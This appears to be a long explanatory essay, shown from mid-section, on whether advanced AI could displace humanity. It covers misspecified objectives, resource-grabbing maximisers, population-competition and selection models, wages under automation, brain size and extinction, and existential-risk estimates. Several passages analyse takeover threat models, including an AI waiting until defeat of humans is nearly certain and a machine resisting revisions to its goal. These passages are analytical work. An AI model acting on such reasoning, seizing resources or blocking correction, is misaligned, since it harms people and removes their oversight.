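Suppose farmland is one of the omitted attributes. Its minimum is zero, and with no farmland most people would starve. The robot only moves resources to the attributes its objective includes, and never seeks power or protects itself from shutdown. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, note that this argument for catastrophic risk does not depend on instrumental convergence.

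The theorem depends on some strong assumptions. It assumes that the robot can redirect all the resources, that more of any attribute its objective mentions always raises its score, and that cutting an omitted attribute always frees resources for a mentioned one. The last assumption fails wherever people help produce what the objective rewards. If the robot needs engineers to keep it running, taking the land that feeds them will lower its score. The theorem also applies only to things the objective leaves out completely, so it would not cover an objective that gave farmland even a small weight.

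Adding terms to an objective can also cause trouble. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system can stay at an instrumental goal or go on to the terminal goal, which its designers want. The terminal goal gives far more reward, but reaching it commits the system to a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designers attach even a small reward to the instrumental goal, a system that maximises its average reward may stay there permanently. Designers could make this mistake by giving a machine a small reward for becoming more intelligent, on the grounds that intelligence helps with everything else.

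Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe ways to avoid the loss. If the robot has to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any rise in its score can be a real gain for the person. Such a robot is hard to build because it would have to protect many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the objective to mention whatever matters most at the time. Small steps then make the person better off if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with human reactions and does not interfere with the revisions. If it might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The need for revisions also raises the question of power again, because a machine that treats its goal as settled would have a reason to prevent them.

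Stopping early might also help, since the total in the website example rises before it falls. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limiting how strongly a system optimises.

### Indifference to one region of the world

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions and ask when an agent will interfere with a region it is indifferent to. The agent acts separately in each region, and its actions can use resources from a common pool or add to it. A larger pool never reduces what the agent can do. The agent values the universe by adding up the values it gives to each region's final state. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same value, whether the region contains a city or a crater.

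A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that gives back the resources it borrows and produces some new ones. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make but later collect more than that. If a region offers a cheap lunch that fits with one of the agent's best plans, and the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its best plans includes taking resources there. The agent then has no reason to avoid taking them, but other best plans may leave them alone. If the region's resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, all of its best plans take resources from the region.

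This result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region. Let Δu be the most that events in the region could change the agent's utility. If the extra resources are worth more than Δu elsewhere, every best plan still takes some of them.

An agent can take resources from a region without emptying it. One that put solar panels on people's roofs and left them otherwise undisturbed would satisfy the theorem. Predicting that the agent will strip the region bare requires the further assumption that each additional unit remains useful and yields more than the agent uses up in taking it.

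Benson-Tilsen and Soares build a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It maximises the number of 1s, weighting some regions more than others. If it gives a region no weight, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, it burns all of that region's bits, or all but one.

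Even if the agent gives the region some weight, it turns the bits there into 1s or burns them for energy, leaving at most one 0. People who lived in the region and wanted a particular mixture of 0s and 1s would probably be disappointed either way.

### What it costs to spare people

An invented example shows how much concern might be enough. A system can reach 100 units of a resource, and people need 20 of them to survive. The system values the resources it uses at the square root of their amount, so each extra unit adds less value than the last. The table compares this case with one where the system has 10,000 units and people still need 20.

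| Illustrative budget | 100 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the system if it takes everything | 10 | 100 |
| Value if it leaves people 20 units | 8.94 | 99.90 |
| Cost of sparing people | 1.06, or 10.6% of the maximum | 0.10, or 0.1% of the maximum |

Suppose the system also gives human survival a value of 0.5. With 100 units, sparing people brings its total to 9.44, which is less than the 10 it would get by taking everything, so it doesn't spare them. With 10,000 units, sparing them brings the total to 100.4, which is more than the 100 it would get by taking everything, so it does. A concern too small to protect people when resources are scarce can therefore be enough when resources are plentiful. This supports the hope that an AI with a whole solar system would spare people if it cared about them slightly.

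A system could also lose more than it gains from conflict. If attacking people carried a risk of losing everything, a risk above 10.6% would deter the system with 100 units, and a risk above 0.1% would deter the one with 10,000. If a war instead destroyed a fixed 25 units, it would not be worth fighting to gain 20, however much the system already had.

People who trade for the 20 units they use must supply something worth more than 20 units to the system, whether it has 100 units or 10,000. In a larger system, supporting people out of kindness takes a smaller share of the resources, but their work is no more valuable.

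If the system is indifferent to people, gains nothing from trading with them and loses nothing in a conflict, it always does better by taking their resources. Even if it had a million units, and sparing people would reduce its result by only 0.001% of the maximum, it would still do better by taking their 20 units. A slight reason to spare them would be enough to outweigh that loss, but under these conditions the system has none.

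This result also depends on the square root. If the system valued every unit equally, it would lose 20 by sparing people in both cases, and a concern worth 0.5 would never be enough to outweigh that. If it had no use for more than 80 units, it would lose nothing by sparing people.

In a related argument, Sharadin points out that disempowering humanity has expected losses as well as gains for an AI, and that an AI should not be expected to try it if the losses are larger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior AI would find it easy, so its expected losses would be low. In the example with 10,000 units, the chance of defeat would have to be below one in a thousand for an attempt to be worthwhile, but a patient system could wait until it was that sure of winning.

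### Competition between two populations

In the budget, one decision-maker divides up a fixed stock. Ecologists often model competition without any decision-maker, using the Lotka-Volterra competition equations. If H is the number of humans and M the number of machines, these are:

dH/dt = r_H × H × (1 − (H + a × M) / K_H)

dM/dt = r_M × M × (1 − (M + b × H) / K_M)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Each r is how fast a population grows when it is small and has no competitors. The carrying capacities, K_H and K_M, are the largest numbers of humans and machines that the surroundings could support without the other population. The coefficient a is the effect of one machine on humans, relative to the effect of one extra human. If a is 0.9, ten machines use up as much of what humans need as nine humans would. The coefficient b is the equivalent measure of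 the effect of one human on machines.

*Towards Model Discovery Using Domain Decomposition and PINNs* (2024) uses a version of these equations as a test case and describes the possible results in the long run. Either both populations settle at a steady level, or one survives and the other vanishes. To find out which will happen, one can ask whether a few members of one population could increase in a world that the other had already filled. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) defines the fitness of a newcomer by this initial growth rate and relates it to coexistence. Both populations persist if each could increase from small numbers, which requires:

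a × K_M < K_H and b × K_H < K_M

Suppose the carrying capacity is 100 for humans and 150 for machines, and b is 0.5. A few machines can always establish themselves among humans, because a full population of humans uses as much of what machines need as 50 machines would (0.5 × 100), well below 150. If a is 0.9, a full population of machines uses as much of what humans need as 135 humans would (0.9 × 150). The surroundings can support only 100 humans, so the humans die out.

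If a is 0.4, 150 machines use as much as 60 humans would, which leaves room for some humans. The populations stop changing when H = 100 − 0.4M and M = 150 − 0.5H, which gives 50 humans and 125 machines.

The equations have no term for what either population wants. The outcome depends on how far their needs overlap and how many machines there are. When a is 0.9, each machine takes less from people than another person would, but there are enough machines to drive people out. Friendly machines would drive people out as surely as hostile ones, unless their friendliness led them to use less of what people need, which would lower a.

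Humans can coexist with machines and still be severely displaced. In the example, the human population ends up at half the size it could have reached without machines.

The carrying capacities would probably change too if someone kept finding ways to support more machines. With a at 0.4, raising the machines' capacity from 150 to 200 would cut the human population from 50 to 25. At 250, humans would die out. More efficient machines would lower a, but this would move humans further from extinction only if a fell faster than the machines' capacity rose.

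If each population, once established, would prevent the other from increasing, the winner depends on the starting numbers. For example, if a is 0.9 and b is 2, a few machines could not increase among 100 humans, nor could a few humans increase among 150 machines. People would have the advantage of being established first, but could lose it if somebody built many machines at once. Nobody has measured a or b for real machines, although data centres already compete with other users for electricity.

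### When machines depend on people

The competition equations leave out any help one population gives the other, but people currently build, power and repair the machines. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) includes this dependence in a model of natural selection among AI systems, which reproduce when someone deploys more copies or trains a successor.

In Lo and Zhao's model, a unit of AI either uses all its resources to reproduce or gives up a fraction c of them to do something useful for people. They call the first behaviour self-directed and the second aligned. In each AI generation, there is a probability p that a failure hits every system of the same family at once, and people can then restore them. If people prefer to restore the systems that helped them, being helpful works as a kind of insurance against such failures.

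Suppose only people can restore a system, they always identify the helpful systems correctly, and they offer no other reward. Selection then favours an aligned share of p/c, up to 1, where p is the chance of failure and c is the cost. If p is 2% and c is 10%, a fifth of AI activity ends up aligned. The share falls if people sometimes restore the wrong systems or if AI systems can repair themselves.

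The share that survives selection may be too small for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human growth rate is:

natural growth + AI influence × (f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm)

where f is the aligned share. Influence increases as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If it can increase without limit, and aligned activity helps people exactly as much as self-directed activity harms them, f has to be above one half. An aligned share of one fifth would not be enough. If AI can also outgrow humans without their help, Lo and Zhao prove that the human population falls towards zero.

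By contrast, AI cannot drive the number of people to zero in a model where it needs them to recover from failures. As the number of people falls, they restore fewer systems, so each failure does more damage to the AI population. AI then has less influence, and the human population can recover.

If AI has some ability to repair itself, the outcome can depend on chance. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, five failures in the first human generation slowed AI down, and people became numerous enough to make alignment worthwhile. Another run from the same starting point had only one early failure, and AI grew faster while the human population declined towards zero. In 52% of 1,000 runs, the aligned share rose high enough within ten human generations to sustain people.

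That figure depends on the chosen numbers and is not a forecast. The model also assumes that self-directed AI harms people, whereas in the competition equations the harm comes from overlapping needs. The model leaves out the possibility that a population could stay above zero but become too small to be viable.

The protection also depends on people continuing to reward the right systems. This takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefit equally, people who leave the effort to others do better. Lo and Zhao find that selection then eliminates the people who make the effort, and alignment disappears with them. They mention a model by Chakraborty (2026) that also treats humans and AI as two interacting populations but focuses on equilibrium and stability.

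### Whether people could earn enough to live on

People might keep their share of resources by trading their work for it. The principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, is that two sides can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or bake 20 loaves in an hour, and a person can write one report or bake one loaf. Baking a loaf takes the machine as long as writing five reports, but takes the person only as long as writing one. The person and the machine's owner both gain if the person bakes loaves and trades them to the owner for three reports each.

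However, an hour of the person's baking saves the machine only three minutes. If the machine costs £2 an hour to run, nobody will pay the person more than 10 pence an hour. This need not be a disaster, because the machine can bake a loaf for 10 pence, so an hour's wage still buys a loaf.

But bread is made from flour, which takes land to produce. Suppose data centres push up the price of farmland until the flour for one loaf costs 30 pence. A loaf then costs 40 pence, and an hour's work buys a quarter of it. Comparative advantage ensures that the person can gain something by trading, but not that they will gain enough to eat.

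Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a general version of the limit on wages for an economy in which computing power keeps growing and AI, given enough of it, can do every kind of work. In the long run, a person's wage cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replicate their work. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has other uses, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

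Restrepo argues that if people specialised in some essential work and machines did the rest, the arrangement would not last. The machines' output would keep growing while people's stayed fixed, so human work would hold back the economy until someone automated it. People could keep some work that growth does not depend on, and he suggests live performance and hospitality as possible examples, but they would earn less than it would cost to automate that work.

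Restrepo also proves that total wages would not fall below their level in an economy without AI. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much per person as before. This argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that it no longer holds if land or energy is also scarce, because people in the zone would have to compete for it with the AI economy. He thinks AI would limit the damage by helping to expand the supply of such resources. His model includes no minimum that a person needs to stay alive, so a positive wage in it could still be too low to live on.

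*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by the computing power needed to automate them. If enough very demanding tasks always remain, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how demanding human tasks can be, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse, however much people save. According to a summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), full automation takes 20 years in the baseline scenario, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals, growth stalls as well.

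The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo compares total wages with those in an economy with no computing power, so wages could still fall from a peak reached partway through automation. Both papers also suggest that scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for workers.

Korinek and Suh find that society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, even when machines could do them. But this requires someone who wants a human in the job and can pay for one, and an indifferent machine would have no such preference.

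Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect Restrepo's paper with an argument about whether humans would trade with ants. Even a superintelligent AI would have other uses for its time, so it might leave some jobs to much weaker creatures. This is a reason to expect it to pay people something. Whether they could live on the payment depends on what food costs and what else they own.

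### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat things that people can choose as fixed. In the competition equations, a and K_M are constants, but engineers can design machines that use less water or run in places where nothing grows. They can also give a machine a goal with an upper limit, or avoid building one that maximises anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recommend either avoiding powerful maximisers or giving them the right preferences about the regions where people live. They also acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside its environment, and that their model deals only crudely with rivals of similar power.

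Law could deter a machine from taking people's resources without changing its goals. In the example with 100 units, a fine of 25 units for taking people's 20 would exceed the gain, but this works only while someone can enforce it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) proposes building machines that, as people often do, count a penalty for wrongful actions when they work out their rewards. That internal penalty might deter a machine even when nobody could punish it.

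Ownership matters as much as wages. When land becomes scarce, its owners receive more rent. Restrepo argues that people's combined income from work, land and other scarce resources would still rise in an AI economy. Average income could rise without everyone benefiting, though. A landowner could live on rent even if their work had become almost worthless, while someone without property might starve. Restrepo mentions treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns, which would give everyone something to live on as long as governments could collect the money.

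The competition equations would count only the machines that draw on Earth's resources, and not, for example, those that run on sunlight in the asteroid belt. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an indifferent agent can use resources both in space and on Earth, and that it will do so unless taking Earth's resources uses up more than it gains. They estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on it contain about 100 million. Burning all that living matter would therefore yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so over time the agent would gain more from the sunlight, which crops also need.

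Distance could still protect people if moving energy or equipment between Earth and space took enough resources. But a machine built on Earth would have to use Earth's resources to leave, and people would be competing with it in the meantime.

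## Whether intelligence helps a species survive

In the population models, a species persists, whatever its intelligence, if it can get enough of what it needs and replace its dead. Intelligence might help with both. People have used it to store food for the winter, live in places too cold to survive without clothes, and eradicate smallpox, and there are now more than eight billion of them. It is therefore natural to assume that intelligence helps a species survive, whatever that species does to others.

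### The case against general intelligence

David Klotz, in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), argues that nobody has established that intelligence helps a species survive. He measures success by how long a lineage lasts, because measures such as technology favour humans from the start. Cyanobacteria have existed for roughly 3 billion years, horseshoe crabs for over 450 million and crocodilians for about 250 million, all without anything like general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, so horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long.

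Klotz also looks at mass extinctions. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species died out. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. The mammals that survived had modest brains, and larger brains evolved afterwards, as mammals moved into places the dinosaurs had left. Across mass extinctions, a wide geographic range was the trait that most consistently helped a group survive.

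Klotz's last argument is that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species using it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks this is not a coincidence, because the understanding that lets a species control its surroundings also lets it disrupt them in ways it cannot predict. He argues that an artificial general intelligence would have the same weakness even if its goals matched human goals perfectly.

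The comparison of lifespans is much less damaging than it looks, because it compares whole lineages with one species. No single species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years. The equivalent group for humans would be something like the vertebrates, which are even older, and the ancestors of humans lived through the same mass extinctions as the ancestors of the crabs. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so *Homo sapiens* is young but has not done badly. Klotz admits a related problem, that the ancient lineages alive today are the ones that happened to survive. Many equally unintelligent lineages died out.

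Past mass extinctions cannot show whether general intelligence helps a species survive, because no species that had it was alive at the time. But humans live on every continent and eat almost anything, largely because they can work out how to make clothes, boats and cooking fires. If a wide range and a varied diet help species survive mass extinctions, intelligence could help indirectly by making both possible.

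Other organisms can also ruin their own surroundings. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea. The herd grew to about 6,000, ate most of the lichen it needed in winter, and crashed to 42 animals by 1966. The reindeer endangered only one population, whereas a nuclear war could affect people everywhere, so Klotz is right that human technology has greatly increased the scale of the danger. But people, unlike reindeer, can notice when they are running out of a resource they need.

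Klotz's claim that the danger is built into general intelligence therefore depends on the single case of humans, who developed agriculture and then nuclear weapons but have not yet destroyed themselves. He writes that every major capability carries a corresponding existential risk, but spectacles and crop rotation have no obvious one. His argument shows that a lineage can last for an extremely long time without general intelligence. It also shows that 300,000 years is too short a record to prove that general intelligence is safe, though he accepts that it does not prove the opposite.

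### Brain size in birds and mammals

Too few species have general intelligence for biologists to compare, so they compare species with larger and smaller brains instead. The usual measure is relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its body size. This is only a rough guide to intelligence.

*Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) tested the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that a large brain protects an animal by helping it adapt its behaviour to food shortages, predators and other dangers. In data from 303 wild populations of 224 bird species, species with larger brains relative to body size had lower yearly adult death rates, even after allowing for region and for similarities between related birds. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017)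 found that species with larger relative brain sizes also had longer maximum lifespans, using data from 384 species.

Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) gives examples from the study. Between 6% and 12% of cockatoos die each year, compared with about 35% of willow ptarmigans and 50% of spruce grouse, which weigh about as much as some cockatoos but have brains only a quarter to a third the size. These striking cases don't measure the average effect.

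A species' survival depends on how fast it breeds as well as on its death rate, so a low death rate does not make it safe. If half of all adult grouse die each year, each pair has to raise an average of one chick to adulthood every year to keep the population steady. If 10% of adult cockatoos die each year, a pair needs to raise only one chick every five years. If hunters then kill a further 10% of the adults of both species each year, the grouse have to raise 20% more young, but the cockatoos have to raise twice as many, and slow breeders may be unable to do that. Consistent with this, *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* links larger brains to longer lives in parrots, but also reports that the longer-lived species are more likely to be threatened.

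Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, found the same difficulty in mammals. They scored 474 living species from 0 to 4 for extinction risk, based on the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List. They used path analysis to separate a trait's direct connection with risk from its indirect connections through other traits.

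Mammals with larger brains for their size had longer pregnancies, smaller litters and later weaning. Longer pregnancies and later weaning were associated with a higher risk of extinction. In a model containing all the main traits, raising the logarithm of pregnancy length by one unit increased the predicted risk by 0.49 on the model's underlying scale, and doing the same for weaning age increased it by 0.51. The estimate for brain size was 0.41, but its 95% interval ran from −1.07 to 2.11, so the direct effect could have raised the risk, lowered it or done nothing. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that large brains were also directly linked to higher risk only in primates, which they analysed separately.

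The pattern held among 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. It did not appear among 40 species threatened mainly by habitat loss, but that group was too small to support a firm conclusion. The sample also contained too few rodents and bats, which make up a large share of mammal species.

Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, reached the opposite conclusion about an earlier period. Between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, many large mammals died out as the climate changed and humans spread around the world. The researchers compared 50 of these extinct species with 291 living ones, estimating brain size from the volume inside the skull.

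Surviving mammal species had brains 83% larger, on average, than extinct species with similar bodies. The gap was 53% after adjusting for differences between orders of mammals (large groups such as carnivores or primates), and 14% after adjusting for the whole family tree. Most of the raw difference therefore reflects which branches were lost, including the small-brained giant ground sloths and armoured glyptodonts.

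Even the 14% may partly reflect where the animals lived. Many of the small-brained species were in South America and Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters. Body size also mattered more than brain size. Body mass and the family tree explained 81% of the variation in which species died out, and adding brain size raised this to 84%.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Sol and colleagues counted the deaths of individual adults, whereas the mammal studies looked at the loss of species or the risk of it. A large brain can help an animal live longer and still leave its species less able to recover from a fall in numbers. The effect of brain size on the number of young may also differ between birds and mammals. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest that birds with helpless chicks can get help feeding them, so a larger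 brain need not mean fewer young.

The effect of a large brain on survival also seems to depend on the threats a species faces. *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, from the University of Texas at Austin, describes the biologist Eric Abelson's study of 224 carnivore species from 40 million to 12,000 years ago. Those with relatively large brains were much less likely to go extinct, except among the very largest species. *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk*, from Stanford University, describes his comparison of several hundred living mammals, in which those with relatively large brains were more often endangered. A clever animal can find new food after a drought but can do little about a polluted river, and Abelson thinks human pressure now overwhelms any advantage that a large brain gives.

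This explanation is incomplete, because humans were also hunting many of the species in the Late Quaternary study. Perhaps a clever animal could learn to avoid people with spears but not people with guns and bulldozers. Or the earlier extinctions may have already removed many of the large, small-brained mammals that humans could kill most easily. The Red List study included only living species, so it would miss those losses as evidence that small brains raise the risk of extinction.

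*Slowly but Surely*, a 2025 study, found that primate species with larger brains started breeding later, but more of their young survived to adulthood. The study also cites evidence that their populations are more stable. A stable population may do well in ordinary bad years but still recover slowly if hunters kill a large part of it.

None of these studies shows that a larger brain is always good or bad for a species. They also provide little direct evidence about humans. People raise children with help from relatives, pass knowledge between generations and use medicine to keep infants alive, so they avoid much of the reproductive disadvantage that makes other large-brained mammals vulnerable. Humans are probably in greater danger from the technology they build.

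### Natural and self-made hazards

The human record gives some idea of the danger from nature. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reasoned that if natural extinction were likely in any given year, humans would probably not have lasted as long as they have. Suppose the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and every other natural cause were a constant μ a year. The probability of surviving 200,000 years would then be

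(1 − μ)^200,000

If the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in 87,000, humans would have had about a 10% chance of surviving the past 200,000 years. If it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year (about 1 in 140 a century) and probably below 1 in 87,000 (about 1 in 870 a century). Using the longer history of the genus *Homo*, they put the likely limit at 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

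This method may be biased, because humans could not study their own record if they had already died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to change their limits much, and note that the limits agree with how long other mammals and early human species lasted. But the record is not similarly reassuring about dangers that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear weapons.

Human intelligence also makes the species harder to wipe out. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, observes that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across a very wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time. Few other large animals are so well protected against natural disasters. The review adds that new technology may produce weapons or accidents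 that these advantages are not enough to protect against.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2019 study, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with nearly all of the risk coming from hazards that people have created. He put the risk from AI that does not share human values at about 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. He estimated the risk from all natural causes together at about 1 in 10,000.

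These figures are Ord's own judgement, and he presents them as rough. They cover more than extinction, since he also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He also described some developments in AI that raised the risk and others that lowered it.

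No measurement can currently confirm such figures. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and seldom about current facts. Two well-informed people could therefore accept the same evidence and still replace Ord's 1 in 10 with very different estimates.

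Even if Ord's total for human-made hazards were twenty times too high, the corrected figure would still be more than eighty times his estimate for natural ones. This supports Klotz's argument about human-made danger, but not his claim that such danger is inseparable from intelligence.

### Accepting one risk to remove others

Advanced AI might add to the danger but also reduce it, for example by detecting new diseases early or helping to prevent wars. Ord's figures can help show when the reduction would outweigh the added danger. Subtracting the 1 in 10 for AI from the total of 1 in 6 leaves 1 in 15 for everything else.

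This calculation treats all of these as risks of extinction, which overstates the chance of extinction. It assumes that advanced AI carries a single 1 in 10 risk when people first build it and, if they survive, immediately removes every other risk. Without AI, the other risks are assumed to stay at a combined 1 in 15 per century. The chance of survival is then 9/10 with AI, however long the period, and (14/15)^n over n centuries without it.

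| Centuries | Survival with AI | Survival without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 93% |
| 2 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 90% | 71% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% |

AI makes survival less likely over one century but more likely over two, and the break-even point is about 153 years. Someone who cared about the next thousand years would accept a gamble that someone looking only at the next hundred would reject.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. If AI only halved the other risks, to 1 in 30 a century, it would take about 300 years to make up for the danger of building it. If AI brought a new risk of 1 in 15 in every later century, perhaps because each new generation of systems could escape control, it would never make up for that danger. Klotz predicts something close to this second case.

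People might also reduce the other risks without advanced AI. If treaties and better medicine cut them by two thirds every century, to 1 in 45 and then 1 in 135, the chance of survival would level off at just over 90%, so accepting a 1 in 10 risk from AI to remove them would never improve it. If natural hazards were the only other danger, at Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a century, accepting the AI risk would improve the chance of survival only after about 105,000 years. The case for accepting it therefore depends on the dangers people have already created.

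People could delay building advanced AI until more research has made it safer. Suppose that research could reduce its risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, while the other risks continued at 1 in 15 a century. If the research took 50 years, the eventual chance of survival would be about 92%, compared with 90% from going ahead immediately. If it took a century, the chance would be under 89%. The delay would improve the species' chance of survival only if the research took less than about 78 years.

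### What living people stand to gain

These calculations include only the species' chance of survival. Living people also care how long and how well they live, and almost all of them will die within a century whether or not humanity survives.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs the economic gains from AI against the risk of human extinction. In his simplest model, AI makes people 10% richer each year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year they use it. They can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. How long they should continue depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as they grow richer. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer but carry roughly a one in three chance that everyone dies. If extra income loses its value faster, they should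 stop after about four and a half years, with an extinction risk of around 4%.

Being 55 times richer does not serve the species' interest in surviving. Taking even the smaller risk would be a loss in terms of survival unless AI also made later extinction less likely.

Jones finds that people would accept much larger risks if AI also helped them live longer. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first, but an extra decade of healthy life may be worth almost as much as the decade before it. In a 2026 paper on when to develop superintelligence, Bostrom considers the interests of people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now living will eventually die.

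A hypothetical person who expects to live another 40 years is offered a gamble that will either kill them immediately or let them live another 400. If they care only about their expected years of life, they should accept any risk of death below 90%. For the species, the same gamble would mean up to a 90% chance of immediate extinction, and the survivors' longer lives would not make up for that risk.

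Most people would probably refuse such a gamble, partly because they care about their children and about what happens after they die. But the conflict also arises with less extreme numbers. In the earlier example, waiting 50 years to make AI safer raised the species' chance of survival from 90% to 92%, but the person with 40 years left would die before the wait was over.

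## Species that humans displaced without meaning to

Intelligence may have made humans harder to wipe out, but many of the species living alongside them have fared badly. Human history is the closest observed case of a more intelligent species displacing others, and in most cases nobody wanted the displaced species to disappear.

Kristen Saban and John Wiens studied 912 species of plants and animals that have gone extinct in the past 500 years. Invasive species on islands caused most of these losses, according to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*. People bring invasive species to a new place, by accident or for some other purpose, and the species then spread and do damage. IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, reports in *Invasive alien species affect protected areas and most natural ecosystems*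 that invasive species were the only cause of 16% of recorded global extinctions and one of several causes in another 44%. According to IPBES's *Biological invasions on islands*, they most often harm native species by changing the ecosystem (27%) or competing with them (24%), and less often by preying on animals (18%) or eating plants (12%).

The order of causes is different for damage to nature as a whole, which includes the decline of species that still exist. IPBES's *Nature’s Dangerous Decline ‘Unprecedented’* ranks changes in the use of land and sea first, followed by direct exploitation (such as hunting, fishing and logging), climate change, pollution and, last, invasive species. Farming explains much of this. IPBES reports that crops and livestock now use more than a third of the world's land surface and nearly three quarters of its freshwater resources.

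Of these causes, only direct exploitation consists of killing or taking living things on purpose, and even then people seldom want the species gone. Hunters killed enormous numbers of passenger pigeons for meat, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. The thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, was more of an obstacle to people. Farmers in Tasmania blamed it for killing sheep, though they would presumably have been content if it had left the sheep alone. Between 1888 and 1909, the government paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead thylacines.

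Extinction is also much rarer than displacement. By October 2025 the IUCN had assessed about 172,600 species for its Red List and classed about 48,600 of them as threatened, more than fifty times the number of extinct species in Saban and Wiens's study. But Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025) notes that the IUCN has assessed only about 7.5% of known plants and animals, and that biologists have barely studied arthropods, which make up three quarters of animal species. Wiens warns that past extinctions are a poor guide to current threats, because the main danger has shifted from invasive species on islands to habitat destruction on continents.

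### The Bramble Cay melomys

The Bramble Cay melomys was a small brown rodent whose only known home was a coral island in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea. It died out because people far away burned coal, oil and gas, which warmed the air and the oceans. Seawater expands as it warms, and melting ice adds more water, so the sea rose. Storms and extreme tides reached further up the island and flooded it, probably several times. The floods destroyed the plants the animals relied on for food and shelter, and may have drowned some of the animals.

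According to India Environment Portal's *Revealed*, the island's area above high tide fell from 4 hectares in 1998 to 2.5 in 2014, and the area covered by plants fell from 2.2 hectares in 2004 to 0.065 in 2014. That 97% loss of plant cover left a patch about the size of two and a half tennis courts.

Probably fewer than 50 Bramble Cay melomys were left in 2004, and nobody saw one after 2009, Smith (2016) reports in *Extinct*. A short survey in March 2014 found none. Researchers returned that August, intending to take emergency measures to save any survivors, according to the summary of their report on beSpacific. IBTimes UK's *Bramble Cay melomys* reports that they found none in 900 trap-nights (one trap set for one night counts as one), 60 nights of camera trapping and two hours of daytime searching.

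Some doubt remains about whether the Bramble Cay melomys was the first mammal species lost to human-caused climate change. The researchers wrote "probably", and Waller, Gynther and colleagues put the claim as a question in the title of their paper, *The Bramble Cay melomys Melomys rubicola*. The University of Queensland's *Barrier Reef rodent first mammal declared extinct due climate change* (2016) also reports that the species or a close relative might live in the Fly River delta in Papua New Guinea. A few dozen rodents on one low island were also in danger from any bad storm, whatever its cause.

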